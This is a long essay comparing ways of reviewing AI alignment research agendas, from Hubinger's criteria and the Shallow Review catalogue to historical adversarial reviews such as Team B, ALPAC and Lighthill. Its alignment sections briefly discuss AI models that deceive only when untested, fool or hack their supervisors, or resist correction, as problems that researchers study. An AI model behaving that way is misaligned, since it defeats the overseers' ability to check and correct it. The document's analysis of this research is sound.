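Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer. For the 2025 edition of its catalogue, Arb Research spent about two hours on each of roughly 70 agendas, or about 140 hours on the whole field. Nobody can find out in two hours whether an agenda would work. But people who look at all the agendas can notice what a reviewer of one would miss, such as a problem nobody is working on, a programme that has stopped publishing, or an assumption that several plans share.

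Some of the earlier surveys were for donors. From 2016 to 2021, a writer known as Larks reviewed each year's alignment research and compared the charities that produced it. Because donors fund organisations rather than ideas, such surveys mostly evaluate organisations and may never separately evaluate an agenda that several groups share.

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) has a table that lists each group's approach, the problem it is meant to solve, and the estimated number of people working on it. The shard theory team had about four to six people, and the natural abstractions work about two. For Truthful AI, the problem is deception and the approach is to create standards and datasets for measuring truthfulness. A reader comparing the two may wonder how such measurements would catch a model that lies only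 when nobody is testing it, but can't find out from the table.

### Hubinger's four criteria

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, went further in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He assessed every proposal by the same four criteria:

- **Outer alignment.** If a model really tried to do as well as possible on its training objective, would people like the result?
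- **Inner alignment.** How can developers make sure that training produces a model that is trying to achieve that objective, and not something else?
- **Training competitiveness.** Could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford to use the method without losing the lead?
- **Performance competitiveness.** Would the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do?

The first two criteria, outer and inner alignment, correspond roughly to reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. Hubinger thought that earlier writing had concentrated on outer alignment and neglected inner alignment. He included the other two criteria because a proposal to build nothing would be safe but would not stop anyone else from building something dangerous.

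His version of debate shows how the criteria work. The debaters can cross-examine each other and inspect each other's internals, and a debater can win by showing the judge evidence of deception.

To assess outer alignment, Hubinger asked whether giving honest, helpful advice is the strategy most likely to win. It might not be if some positions are harder to defend for reasons unrelated to their truth, such as being more complicated.

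Inner alignment raised two difficulties. The second debater often has to defend an answer it does not believe, so developers need a rule that forbids dangerous deception but permits this kind. The debaters also have to learn what deception looks like inside a model, and to give them examples, developers would seemingly have to produce the deceptive models they are trying to avoid.

On training competitiveness, he noted that systems had learned Go and StarCraft very well by playing against themselves. But debate needs a human judge, which greatly reduces the amount of training data. Developers could train a model to imitate the judge, but that might create new safety problems. On performance, he counted the NEXP theorem in debate's favour, but thought that the difference between NEXP and NP might hardly matter for real models.

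Hubinger's comparison is most useful for showing what the eleven proposals have in common. It does not score or rank them. Five use relaxed adversarial training, in which developers also train the model to lower an overseer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. In his analysis, inner alignment in these five depends on whether the overseer can consistently push the model away from deception. If overseers can't do this, all five fail for the same reason, so a funder who backed all five in case some failed would have less protection than it seemed.

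He warned that he was describing his own versions of the proposals, which their inventors might not endorse. A flaw he found might therefore exist only in his version. He got comments on the paper from several of the people whose ideas he described, including Christiano and Barnes, which makes serious misreadings less likely.

### The shallow reviews

The catalogue's compilers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of what it covers. The first edition, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), summarized each agenda in one sentence and listed critics, funders and resources. It also had a line for qualities such as trustworthy command and operational security, where the compilers wrote only a question mark in at least one entry. They dropped that line in 2024, when they spent about an hour on each entry.

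For 2025 the compilers searched much more systematically. They collected every paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. They added all papers by about 120 safety researchers and a year of posts from two online forums. This produced about 3,300 candidate links. They used a language model to filter out links that looked irrelevant and checked the rest by hand. They then asked ten friends to read the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

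The finished Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. It estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become only 360, so most of the increase probably comes from more thorough searching. The compilers also reorganise their categories each year, so readers can't easily compare the number of agendas under a heading between editions.

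Publication counts are also a poor sign of whether an agenda is succeeding. In the year to November 2025, Arb Research listed 44 outputs under sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Only attempts to make current models misbehave had more, with 57. That same year, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders because the results were disappointing.

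Readers have found mistakes too. Someone from AE Studio, a company with an entry in the 2025 edition, reported that the titles of its three listed outputs appeared to be invented, although the links were correct. The critique listed against its approach did not seem to exist, and the link to it was a placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model had made the errors. This was one entry among many, but the invented critique is a serious error because people use the catalogue to look up the standing objections to an agenda.

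#### Which agendas have died

The compilers move agendas with no public output in the past year to the bottom of the review, and put those known to be inactive in a "graveyard". For most of these agendas, they first ask the people involved whether the review has missed anything. Sorting agendas this way helps newcomers, who might otherwise spend months on a programme that everyone else has left.

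Newcomers can't learn from the list of active agendas why people left one. Iterated amplification has no entry of its own in the 2025 edition. Shard theory had one in 2024, for its "descendents", but not in 2025. Nobody had refuted either agenda as a whole, though Christiano and Turner had moved on to other work. An agenda can also drop off the list while someone is still working on it. One researcher who studies human social instincts as a model for AI was in the 2023 edition but missing from the 2024 one, and the compilers restored the entry when the researcher pointed out the omission.

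It can be unclear whether an agenda has been abandoned. After OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up, a reader questioned why the 2024 edition still listed the team's plan to build an automated alignment researcher. One of the compilers replied that another group at OpenAI seemed to be continuing the work.

### Counting agendas against problems

The 2025 review also matches agendas to 13 problems, which allows readers to look for neglected ones. These are some of the counts that Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives:

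| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence could hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| An agent with a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| Somebody else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
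| Preventing a catastrophe may require plans too complex for people to check | 0 |

The list comes from davidad, who published it in August 2023 with his hopes for solving each problem. The compilers call the problems "noncanonical" and attribute them to one view of the field, which they label orthodox. A researcher who rejects that view might not think the fifth row describes a real problem, and in that case would not worry that it lists only six agendas.

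The compilers assigned agendas to problems by their "best guess" about which problems each agenda would affect *if it succeeded*. Sparse coding counts towards the first three rows of the table, so it is one of the 24 agendas on specifying values, though its researchers mainly try to find out what happens inside a network. The 13 counts add up to 128, so many of the roughly 70 agendas appear more than once. An agenda with three workers, such as the learning-theoretic agenda, counts as much as one with large teams at AI companies.

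The guesses can also be wrong. In 2024 the head of a small agent foundations group asked the compilers to remove one of the problems from its entry. The group was trying to understand such problems better, which might help other agendas solve them, and did not expect to solve most of them itself.

The numbers at the bottom of the table are low partly because of what the compilers left out. They don't cover policy or strategy, which includes much of the work on competition between developers, and in 2024 they omitted the problem in the last row as largely outside their scope. The 6 for corrigibility is harder to explain this way. It gives a funder reason to look closer, but they would still have to find out whether researchers have overlooked the problem, find it too hard, or think it is misconceived.

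Adding up agendas as if they all contributed to one goal is also risky. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that researchers use "alignment" for several aims, and that work promoting one can be counterproductive for another.

### Asking experts to rate research areas

Instead of relying on a few compilers' judgement, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked specialists. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 took part. The respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

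- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of an AI disaster that killed more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

An area's score was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability. The researchers ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings of each kind. Forecasting which new abilities would appear as models grow came first. The agendas in earlier sections did less well:

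| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Iterated amplification | 47 | 4.00 | 3.22 |
| Embedded agency, a part of agent foundations | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 |

The exact ranks mean very little, because only 6 to 11 people rated each of these areas. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area would have dropped to sixth place.

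Many respondents were also probably rating their own field, because O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had written important papers in each area and asked them to rate what they knew. This makes it unsurprising that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. Low scores are more informative, since people seldom have a reason to underrate their own work. Recursive reward modeling, a relative of amplification, ranked 63rd, with an average importance of only 3.22 from nine raters.

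Respondents largely agreed that validating and applying interpretability methods was worthwhile, but they disagreed more about circuit analysis than about almost any other area. They answered between December 2024 and March 2025, months before Google DeepMind announced its pragmatic turn. So the doubts that led to that decision were already common among specialists, or at least among the few who replied.

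O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of tractability puts long-term programmes at a disadvantage. They list eliciting latent knowledge and amplification among the areas that respondents thought important but hard to advance with $10 million in two years. Their importance ratings do not include an estimate of how likely an area is to work, a limitation they share with Soares's verdicts and the shallow review's problem counts. Raters had to assume that an area's core challenges had been solved, so someone who thought amplification was doomed could still give it a 5.

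A newer exercise, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), covers AI security rather than alignment. Its organisers interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 people refined a list of priorities and scored them by importance and cost-effectiveness. Unlike an online questionnaire, a discussion lets participants correct one another before they score, but 14 people is an even smaller group than the 53 who answered the earlier survey.

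### Documents that everyone can sign

In April 2025, researchers and officials met in Singapore and produced a shared list of priorities, the Singapore Consensus. It grouped research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it did not rank them.

The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several Chinese companies. The organisers based the draft on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by 29 governments, and on other lists of research priorities. They revised it through several rounds of comments to bring out "points of broad consensus". Casper, who had criticised how interpretability researchers measured their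 progress, was one of three lead writers.

Agreement among so many people from rival companies and countries is good evidence that a problem is real. But drafting by consensus tends to remove the claims a critic most needs to make, because an agenda's supporters are unlikely to agree that it will fail. For example, the contributors can agree that people need ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems without agreeing on whether debate would provide one.

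The 2026 edition does criticize the field as a whole. It adds a fourth group of priorities, on helping society withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also concludes that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. An agenda could meet all four of Hubinger's criteria and still produce methods that developers don't use.

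## Adversarial review of programmes in defence, intelligence and science funding

Governments and research funders have sometimes asked people to attack a programme or an official view, whereas the organisers of the Singapore Consensus looked for claims that everyone could sign. Several of these adversarial reviews are decades old, so people can now check what the decision-makers did and whether the critics were right. It matters who commissioned each review, who chose the critics and what information the critics could see.

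### Team B

During the Cold War, US intelligence agencies jointly wrote regular estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. By the mid-1970s, outsiders had good reason to doubt them. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes large errors in both directions. In December 1957 the agencies expected up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but there were four. In 1966 they expected between 800 and 1,200 by mid-1976, but there were about 1,600.

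The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advised President Ford, thought recent intelligence estimates made the Soviet Union look less dangerous than it was. In August 1975 its chairman proposed a competing analysis of the same data. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), board members helped choose the three outside teams. Two teams studied missile accuracy and air defences. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives.

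Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team on objectives. Its report, published within the government as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says that its members were picked because they were "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. They had to decide whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimators believed and, if so, explain what the estimators had done wrong. They could see the estimators' data, but had only twelve weeks to read it and write a report.

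Pipes and his colleagues concluded that Soviet leaders wanted nuclear superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. They thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. They criticised the estimators for "mirror-imaging", which meant assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. In their view, the estimators also relied too heavily on hard data, such as satellite photographs, and neglected soft data, such as the writings of Soviet officers.

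#### Whether Team B was right

The CIA's internal assessment *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (February 1977) upheld much of the criticism of method. It reviewed the estimates since 1960 and agreed that analysts had neglected soft data in the late 1960s. It also found mirror-imaging in the estimators' assumption that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with rough equality in missiles, although Soviet military writings available at the time pointed to a desire for more. But the assessment did not accept that political pressure explained the low forecasts, and it criticised Team B's own picture of Soviet aims as "asserted, not documented".

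Team B's forecasts did badly. Garthoff compares several of them with what people learned later:

| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | 500 by 1984 | 235 |
| Mobile defences against missiles | The Soviet Union would field them | It did not |
| SS-20 missiles | It might upgrade them to intercontinental range | It did not |
| Military spending | No sign that the civilian economy was holding it back | Soviet leaders had just slowed its growth, and kept it slow for nine years |

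Garthoff had drafted estimates for the CIA and helped negotiate arms control agreements, which Team B distrusted, so he is not a neutral judge. But the number of bombers doesn't depend on his opinions. All the errors exaggerated the threat, as one would expect from a team chosen for its pessimism.

US intelligence had found no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound. Team B treated this lack of evidence as a bad sign, but the threat never appeared. Interpreting missing evidence this way protects a theory from almost any observation.

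Team B found a real weakness in the official method and then used a worse method itself. It showed that analysts had ignored Soviet writings, but not that those writings could predict how many bombers the Soviet Union would build.

#### What decision-makers did with it

Team B had little direct effect on the estimates. The New York Times reported in December 1976 that Team B had reversed the official view, which the Senate committee called incorrect. Garthoff agrees that the effect was small. Some of the CIA's statements about Soviet aims became more cautious, and Air Force intelligence officers, who already held similar views, gained support. He attributes any later moves towards Team B's figures to new evidence, such as missile tests in 1977 and 1978 that went better than expected.

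The public effect was larger. Somebody leaked the conclusions to the press, although Bush and the board's chairman had told participants to keep them secret. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes the historian Anne Cahn, who wrote that officials in the new Carter administration paid little attention to the reports, but that the main conclusions had by then appeared in public repeatedly. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who admired Team B, observed in 1978 that its views had gone from heresy to respectability in about a year. It was then too early to know whether its forecasts for the 1980s were right.

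#### The dispute over how to choose critics

The Senate committee did not try to decide whose estimates were correct. It accepted that outside review was legitimate, but said the choice of reviewers had "predetermined" the outcome of the review of Soviet objectives. It also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to argue with famous and articulate opponents. By contrast, the committee called the two technical teams' contribution constructive. Their members and the official analysts changed each other's minds on some points.

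Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates gloomier. Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the estimators, because the purpose was to find out why the estimators had gone wrong. He said a similar exercise in 1962 would rightly have used sceptics of the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of two opposing estimates without asking which is true.

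Moynihan's argument justifies asking a one-sided team to find faults, because other people can check each fault. It doesn't justify relying on that team's forecast. If a board selects pessimists and they return a pessimistic answer, decision-makers learn almost nothing new. Wallop's objection was sound, but later evidence has mostly gone against the team he was defending. Some of the faults Team B found in analysts' methods may still have lasted. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that US analysts still make some of the same mistakes, such as viewing each weapons programme in isolation.

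### Israel's devil's-advocate office

Team B disbanded after one report, but Israeli military intelligence has kept a permanent office of critics for half a century. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel when they attacked in October 1973, although Israeli intelligence had information that should have alerted it. After an official inquiry, military intelligence set up a small department to challenge its own assessments. People often call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "the opposite is likely".

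Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, describes how internal critics in Israeli military intelligence were supposed to work. They were experienced officers, known for unusual ideas and respected by the analysts they criticised. They wrote papers against the research division's conclusions and sent them straight to the head of military intelligence and all major decision-makers. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considered unlikely. Any other analyst could write a "different opinion" memo disagreeing with their own department, and Kuperwasser said that senior officers did not hold this against them. He had run the research division until 2006, so he was describing critics of his own work and a culture he had helped to lead.

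He admitted that analysts seldom wrote such memos, and suggested that the official assessments may already have included their views. Another possibility is that analysts felt less free to dissent than he thought. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, dozens of military intelligence reservists complained to Israel's state comptroller that their superiors silenced dissent, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*.

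#### The cost of constant disagreement

If an office objects to every assessment, right or wrong, its objection alone is no evidence of an error, so readers have to judge its reasons each time. Majalla argues that the office was bound to be wrong most of the time, that its assessments rarely proved correct, and that senior officials gradually stopped listening.

Three Israeli writers with access to internal documents published a history of the office in 2023. According to a review of the book, INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, they think the office is valuable because it makes the research division compete, so that analysts state and defend their assumptions. They would not judge it by how often it was right. This aim is reasonable but hard to measure, and by this standard the office could count as a success even if it never prevented a mistake.

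The same historians say that critics who set out to shock their colleagues damage the relationships they depend on, and may then lose access to the discussions where analysts form their views. They add that assessments are hard to attack when they are vague or combine several claims. They would prefer critics to talk more with the analysts while still confronting them. Attempts to create similar bodies in Israel's other intelligence agencies, or a single body for all of them, did not go well.

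They found that the office worked best when the head of military intelligence trusted the person running it. The office gets its standing from the organisation it is meant to challenge, so a new head can reduce its influence without changing its duties.

#### The warnings of September 2023

Before the Hamas attack, most Israeli officials believed that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that the unit's head challenged this belief four times in the three weeks before the attack. He wrote papers on 21 and 26 September, gave a talk on the 26th and spoke at a meeting the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations.

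The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* notes that the office had shrunk to a handful of people and that senior officials ignored both papers. It recommends training every analyst to question assumptions rather than depending on a few people whose job is to disagree.

The quoted account of the warnings comes from a letter the office's head wrote in December 2023, when he had reason to present his record favourably. But he gave dates and said that decision-makers throughout the army and government had received the papers, so others could contradict him if he was wrong. He had predicted a confrontation, but not an invasion by more than a thousand fighters. He was still right about the central question, and officials had his argument more than a week before the attack.

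He had the access and the direct line to decision-makers that reformers had recommended after 1973. But he seems to have lacked any rule that obliged somebody to answer him or to look for evidence that would settle the matter. Such a rule could, for example, have required the research division to list what it would expect to see if he was right, and collectors could then have looked for it.

Marchio recounts in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War* that Colby proposed a similar office for the United States after 1973, but that it was never created. The idea later helped officials set up the CIA's Red Cell, a group that challenges accepted views, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

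### Physicists reviewing weapons

#### Two laboratories that check each other

Two US laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, design the nuclear parts of the country's warheads. The government founded Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so scientists must judge from simulations, smaller experiments and inspections whether ageing warheads would still work. The laboratories' directors report their assessments to the government each year. Congress requires them to use "red teams" to challenge the assessments, and scientists at each laboratory also examine the other's weapons.

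The US weapons laboratories choose their own reviewers, who have the security clearances and computer codes to repeat much of the original analysis. In 2015 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, judged peer review at the laboratories to be generally healthy. It also wanted the laboratories to practise designing weapons in competition, because reviewing a design does not exercise all the skills needed to make one.

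This arrangement avoids some of the problems of the Israeli office. The reviewers are not obliged to object, they have their own programmes to run, and they know that the other laboratory will review their work in turn. Expecting that review could make them more careful or more lenient. Neither laboratory conducts full nuclear tests any more, so nobody can compare the reviewers' verdicts with test results to find out which. The two laboratories could also make the same mistake, because they rely on similar physics and much of the same old test data.

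#### The study of directed-energy weapons

President Reagan's 1983 proposal for a defence against Soviet missiles became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Its planners hoped to use lasers and particle beams to destroy missiles shortly after launch. The American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, decided to examine whether these directed-energy weapons were feasible.

The society itself chose the study group. The laser physicists Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led it, and its members included people from universities, industry and the weapons laboratories. The government gave them access to classified work. The group finished its report in 1986, and the society published an unclassified version in April 1987, after officials spent months reviewing it for secrets.

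The group compared the power and beam quality that each weapon would need with what experimenters had achieved. It found that every candidate had to improve by a factor of at least 100 in one or both respects. It also concluded that, even in the best circumstances, researchers would need ten years or more of intensive work just to find out whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack. The group did not assess interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it, or whether the United States should want a missile defence at all.

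Programme officials called the study too pessimistic and continued the research. They were already planning a first stage that used interceptors instead of beams, and Congress was already giving the programme less money than Reagan had asked for. It is therefore hard to tell how much difference the study made, although it gave sceptics in Congress an authority to cite.

The group's technical verdict has held up. An American airborne laser destroyed missiles in a test in 2010, but the Pentagon ended the programme soon afterwards. No country is known to have deployed a directed-energy weapon against long-range ballistic missiles. It probably helped that the question was quantitative, because physicists who supported or opposed the initiative could all calculate how bright a laser has to be to burn through a missile's skin.

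### Two reviews that ended research

The physicists had no control over the budget they were writing about, but two reviews of research on intelligent machines were read by people who could stop its funding and did so.

#### ALPAC and machine translation

In 1954 researchers at Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated a few dozen selected Russian sentences into English. Over the next decade US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation. In 1964 the three main sponsors (the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA) asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories chaired it, and the other six members included linguists, a psychologist and two people who had worked on machine translation.

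The committee examined translations from existing systems, heard from researchers and users, and studied what the government paid human translators. In its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, it found no shortage of translators. Machine translations were slower to produce, less accurate and more expensive than human ones once people had corrected them. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended spending on tools to help human translators and on computational linguistics as a science.

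The agencies followed the negative half of this advice and cut nearly all their support for machine translation. American research on it almost stopped for more than a decade.

The historian John Hutchins later argued that the committee had asked too narrow a question. It mainly considered US government agencies, which needed Russian scientific texts translated into English. It paid little attention to readers who would accept a rough translation if it came quickly, or to countries such as Canada that have to publish everything in two languages. The US Air Force began using a system called Systran in 1970, the European Commission adopted it a few years later, and Canada began to translate weather forecasts by computer in the late 1970s.

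ALPAC was right that the methods of 1966 would not soon produce good translations of ordinary texts. Researchers achieved that much later, by training systems on very large collections of human translations. But the committee was wrong about usefulness, because machine translation became useful within about four years, even though it was not yet as good as a human translator.

#### Lighthill and artificial intelligence

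In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for most of the country's academic research on artificial intelligence, asked Sir James Lighthill to review the field alone. Lighthill was a distinguished expert on the mathematics of fluids and had never worked on AI. He read the literature, consulted researchers and wrote a short report, which the council published in 1973 with replies from people in the field.

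Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he was scathing about the work meant to connect the two, which included general-purpose robots and problem-solving programs. One of his main arguments was the "combinatorial explosion": a program that searches through possible sequences of actions soon has far too many to consider. With ten choices at each step, for example, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans. He concluded that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones.

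Researchers answered Lighthill in print and in a televised debate. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He also objected that Lighthill had left out what McCarthy considered the actual subject, the study of how any system, living or not, can solve problems and reach goals.

The council went on to support AI at only a few universities, and British researchers usually blame the report for a loss of confidence in the field that lasted about a decade. The government began to spend heavily again in 1983, largely because Japan had announced an ambitious computing programme. The historian Jon Agar found that the council had steered Lighthill before he wrote his supposedly independent report. Agar also traced the verdict to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems.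 If he is right, the council could have predicted much of the verdict from its choice of reviewer, as Ford's advisory board could with Team B.

Lighthill was right that the search methods of his time would not lead to general-purpose robots, but wrong that the middle part of AI had no future of its own. Today a single kind of neural network, trained in much the same way, can translate, write programs and control robots. The council's cuts left few people in Britain able to work towards this. Nobody knows whether British researchers would have made much faster progress with steady funding, because computers in the 1970s were so slow.

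Neither funder arranged a test that could have overturned the verdict. The US agencies might have kept funding two or three machine translation groups and reviewed the field again after five years. They could then have considered the Air Force's experience with Systran when deciding whether to resume broader funding.

### An experiment designed by rivals

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree plan an experiment together and agree in advance which results would count against each of them. The largest example so far concerns consciousness. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded it, and the Cogitate Consortium published the results in Nature in 2025.

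The consortium tested two theories. In global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a central role. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, which its supporters expect mainly towards the back of the brain.

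Leading supporters of both theories helped to design the experiment and agreed to its predictions, but laboratories without a stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with three methods, including electrodes inside the skulls of patients who already had them for medical reasons.

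| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Workspace: the prefrontal cortex carries the content of what people see | It did for broad categories, but not for some details, such as which way a face was turned |
| Workspace: a burst of activity occurs when a picture appears and again when it disappears | The second burst was mostly missing |
| Integrated information: activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the picture does | Supported in some areas |
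| Integrated information: areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised during that time | Not found |

Each theory therefore failed a prediction that its own supporters had chosen. None of the supporters abandoned their theory. They emphasised the predictions that had succeeded and tried to explain the failures by the limits of the experiment. In Lakatos's terms, they had risked predictions from the protective belt and kept the hard core. After the first results came out in 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained, among other things, that the experiments had not tested its central claims.

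The result is still useful because nobody can say that hostile critics invented the failed predictions, and anyone who revises a theory now has to explain a missing burst of activity or missing synchrony. The two camps had agreed on the predictions to compare the results with, but never on which result would make them abandon a theory, so they could still disagree about how much a failure should count.

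### What sound reviews and influential reviews had in common

The reviews by Team B, ALPAC and Lighthill changed what people did or believed, although each was wrong about something important. The head of Israel's devil's-advocate office was right but apparently had no influence.

| Critics | Influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Team B on Soviet objectives | Small on the estimates, large on public debate | Right about some faults of method, wrong about most of the forces they forecast |
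| ALPAC | Sponsors cut nearly all US work on machine translation | Right about quality in the near term, wrong about usefulness |
| Lighthill | Deep cuts in British AI research | Right about the methods of the time, wrong about the field's prospects |
| American Physical Society | Hard to separate from other pressures on the budget | Right so far |
| Israel's devil's advocate in September 2023 | None that anyone has reported | Right about a coming confrontation |

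The more accurate reviews addressed narrower questions. The physicists asked how much brighter a laser would have to become, and Team B's technical panels dealt with missile accuracy and air defences. The reviewers who went wrong usually began with a similar question but went on to make a broad forecast. Pipes's team moved from faults in the estimates to Soviet plans for the next decade, and Lighthill moved from the failure of search methods to the future of a whole field.

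The choice of critics also mattered. The Physical Society's group included people from the laboratories that were trying to build the weapons, who would probably have caught careless objections. Team B had nobody to do this, and Lighthill worked alone. ALPAC is a partial exception, because its members knew the subject and had good evidence, and their mistake came from the sponsors' idea of what translation was for.

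Reviewers in the weapons cases seem to have needed secret or internal information, but it was not enough to make them accurate. Team B could see the same data as the official estimators and was less accurate on several points.

The influence of these reviews depended mainly on who read them. ALPAC and Lighthill wrote for organisations that controlled the money and could act on the criticism by doing less. The sponsors largely neglected ALPAC's positive recommendations, which required new money and ideas. Team B had allies in the press and the armed forces who already agreed with it. In September 2023 the Israeli officer was asking his readers to immediately give up a belief that most of them shared. Roll, in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel*, finds a similar pattern over a longer period. Repeated errors led to several reviews of Israel's defence institutions, but officials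 only partly adopted the recommendations, because the institutions resisted and senior politicians lacked the resolve to overrule them.

A sponsor who wanted a review to be sound and influential could combine features from each case by letting the programme's supporters and critics each choose some of the reviewers, giving all the reviewers the internal data, and asking separate questions whose answers people can check. The sponsor could also commit in advance to a written reply and a date for a follow-up review. No review described here had all of these features, so the combination is untested. These cases are also famous, and reviews usually become famous by causing an uproar or preceding a disaster. Historians are much less likely to write about a committee that quietly persuaded a funder to drop a bad programme.

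## Whether criticism changed a programme's direction

The agencies that funded machine translation read ALPAC's report in 1966 and cut funding, so historians can easily connect the review to the cuts. Alignment programmes usually change more gradually. A researcher reads several criticisms, runs some disappointing experiments, sees a few colleagues leave, and starts working on something else. Somebody has objected to nearly every agenda, so after almost any change a critic can say they objected first, whether or not the criticism caused it.

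A claim that criticism changed a programme should therefore meet four conditions:

1. People can date the change, at least roughly. It might be a cancelled grant, an abandoned method or a goal that somebody lowered.
2. The criticism came first.
3. The researchers themselves give the criticism as a reason.
4. No other explanation accounts for the change equally well. The usual rivals are the researchers' own failed experiments, new AI capabilities, funding, and staff leaving.

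Researchers' stated reasons for changing direction are valuable evidence but not conclusive. They may thank a critic out of politeness, or forget an objection that slowly changed their minds. In the comparison below, the link between a criticism and a change is strong if it meets all four conditions, moderate if the criticism was probably one cause among several, and weak if there is little more evidence than that the change came after the criticism.

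### Christiano's changes of mind

The best evidence that criticism changed part of an agenda comes from the comments on *Prize for probable problems*. Wei Dai asked for examples of arguments that had changed Christiano's plans, and Christiano named three. One was an earlier comment by Dai about security amplification, which had ruled out some lines of argument and forced Christiano to lower his overall goals. Christiano thought the point was so simple that he should have seen it in advance. He believed his scheme survived in a slightly different form.

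Another criticism was Jessica Taylor's argument against repairing Solomonoff induction with importance weights. Taylor's work and conversations with people at MIRI also led to the third change, which concerned Christiano's idea of consulting a person whenever a set of predictors disagreed. The critics persuaded him that describing an honest predictor would take a fairly large number of extra bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, so 20 bits would mean about a million candidates. With so many, even a good limit on how often the system had to consult a person would be mediocre, and Christiano became pessimistic about the method.

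These changes meet the standard well. Christiano gave no exact dates, but all three had happened by spring 2018, and he named the arguments responsible. He had no failed experiments on these questions that could explain the changes instead. However, all three changes were to components of his programme, and he kept working towards the same overall scheme.

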